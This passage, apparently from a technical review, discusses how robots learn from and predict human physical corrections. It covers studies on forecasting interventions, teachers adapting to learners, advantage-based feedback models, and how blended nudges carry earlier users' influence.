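The goal error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the robot's probabilities and the correct ones, which is zero when they match perfectly. The corrected path is the best single guide to what the person wants, and the motion before it is the best single guide to when they will step in. The fifth method, which combined both sources, did well on both tasks, with the lowest goal error and nearly the lowest forecasting error. However, it was not significantly better than the best single source on either task.

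The sixth method, an adaptation of *MILE*, did significantly worse than the combined method on both tasks, and its goal error rose further with people who were not in its training data. This is only weak evidence against the original, because *MILE* scores the person's action and the robot's by the same reward, while the adaptation learns a separate value function for each.

To test whether order mattered, Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the sequence of learned values before forecasting. The forecasts got significantly worse for five of the six methods. The exception was the point-by-point method, which doesn't learn from what happens before a correction.

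They conclude that forecasting depends on how the values change over time, but people may instead react only to how bad things look right now. Shuffling would still spoil the forecast in that case, because the network could no longer identify the current value. Keeping the latest value in place and shuffling only the earlier ones would distinguish between the two explanations.

The forecasting task was also narrower than the problem a working robot would face. It included only attempts that someone corrected, so the network had to predict when a correction would come, but not whether one would. The network was also given the correct goal. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) comes closer to the practical problem. Its robot learns to recognise the moments just before people intervene so that it can adjust its own motion then. In a marker-insertion task, the detector identified 17 of 36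 corrections that were not in its training data.

The same work shows why a detector should be trained on the moments before a correction. In ten runs without a person, a detector trained on what the robot sensed *during* corrections never responded, whereas one trained on the moments before them responded every time. During a correction, the person moves the arm into situations that it may never reach by itself.

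### First corrections of a robot that never learned

In the experiments with the coloured holes, people could correct the arm several times in one attempt, but the 2025 study and the February 2026 analysis used only the first correction from each attempt. They therefore can't show how a second push depends on the first.

The arm also followed paths prepared in advance rather than learning from participants, although the researchers told them that it was learning and that their pay depended on its success. When someone let go, the arm moved to the nearest hole, and the correction did not change its next attempt.

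According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people who have shown a robot what to do naturally assume that it won't repeat the mistake, and they judge what it has learned from how its behaviour changes. Each participant with the incompetent arm corrected it more than 40 times in an hour and saw no improvement. Some may have concluded that correcting it was pointless, or that they were doing it badly. The experiments therefore can't show whether participants were responding to the arm's incompetence or to its failure to learn from their corrections.

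The participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, even though the robot's behaviour was fixed.

### How people adapt to a learner

People adjust their teaching to what they believe the learner has understood. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014), 59 people with almost no experience of robots taught a humanoid eight everyday actions, such as wiping a window or hanging up a phone. The robot followed the demonstration with its eyes, looked around at random or stared at one spot. It then copied either the exact movement or only the end result, and it kept to the same kind of copying each time a person repeated an action. Both its gaze and its copying changed how people moved during demonstrations.

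A person's judgment of an action can also depend on what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog behaved passably and took the same first step, which people rated on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

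MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the total reward the learner can expect from its usual behaviour, so the advantage, A, is how much better or worse this action is than usual. As a learner adopts a good action, the advantage of that action shrinks to zero and the praise stops. This would explain why trainers give less feedback over time, although tiredness would too. The ratings fit this account only loosely, because the group whose dog had been passable all along saw no change in its behaviour, so their ratings should have averaged about zero, but they were more negative than any other group's.

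If pushes work similarly, their meaning changes as the robot improves. In the first week, a push may show that the arm is close to hitting the laptop. A month later, an equally hard push may mean only that the arm came a little nearer than usual. A robot with a fixed observation model would infer the same preference from both pushes. However, the dog trainers had to rate every step, whereas a person at a desk can choose not to push.

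Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, tried to organise such findings with a scale of how closely teaching and learning are linked. The scale runs from robots that learn nothing from the interaction, through those that update once after the session and those that update at intervals during it, to those that update continuously. They placed each system on the scale twice, once for what the robot does and once for what the teacher can see. Applying this to 20 published studies, they found that teachers adapt to the learning they perceive, exaggerating their movements and adjusting their timing even when the robot is not learning at all.

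The idea is useful, but the review provides only weak support for it. All 20 studies come from the reference list of one earlier paper, and none used a robot whose learning was purely continuous. At least one classification also looks wrong. Dallas and colleagues cite the RLIF method among systems where feedback has no lasting effect, but Korkmaz and Bıyık, who tested it against their own method, describe it as training the robot online from people's interventions.

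In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight people experienced in operating robots remotely supervised robots that were still training. They tended to step in when a robot's progress stalled. Judged against a reference solution, the assumption that a correction improves on what the robot was doing held for only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant and task.

### Pushes that contain the robot's own motion

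The next push can depend on earlier ones even if people never change their expectations. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, showed this with simulated users who follow fixed rules. Several users take turns correcting a robot, which retrains after each session. Some take over completely. Others only nudge it, and the action that the robot records is then a blend:

a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_person

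Here α is the fraction of the way the person moves the robot's action towards the one they want. When α is 0.3, the recorded "correction" is still 70 per cent the robot's own action.

Suppose someone wants the robot to pass 10 centimetres further to the right. If the robot was going straight, a nudge with α at 0.3 moves it 3 centimetres to the right. But if an earlier user had taught it to veer 5 centimetres left, the same nudge results in 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 10, or half a centimetre to the left. A robot that learns from the blended action therefore learns the first user's leftward veer again from the second user's correction.

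The update rule used for pushes avoids part of this problem because it learns from the difference between the intended path and the planned one, which cancels out the robot's own contribution. Pathak and Krishna tried a similar repair to remove one user's influence from the robot. They kept only each remaining user's nudge and added it to what the robot would have done without the removed user. This removed only some of the influence, because that user had also changed where the robot went, and so which situations the others saw and corrected.

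To measure the effect, they compared the normal robot with a control in which every user corrected the starting version, trained only on demonstrations, so nobody saw the results of anyone else's corrections. They deleted one user's corrections, retrained on the rest and measured how far the result was from a robot that user had never corrected. With takeovers in a simple delivery task, the error was 3.8 thousandths of a unit in both versions. With nudges of 0.3, it was 4.7 thousandths in the normal version and 2.3 in the control. These errors are small for a robot whose largest action is 50 thousandths, but about half of the error with nudges came from users correcting a robot that others had already changed. The experiments with the coloured holes resemble the control because no correction changed the robot that people saw next.
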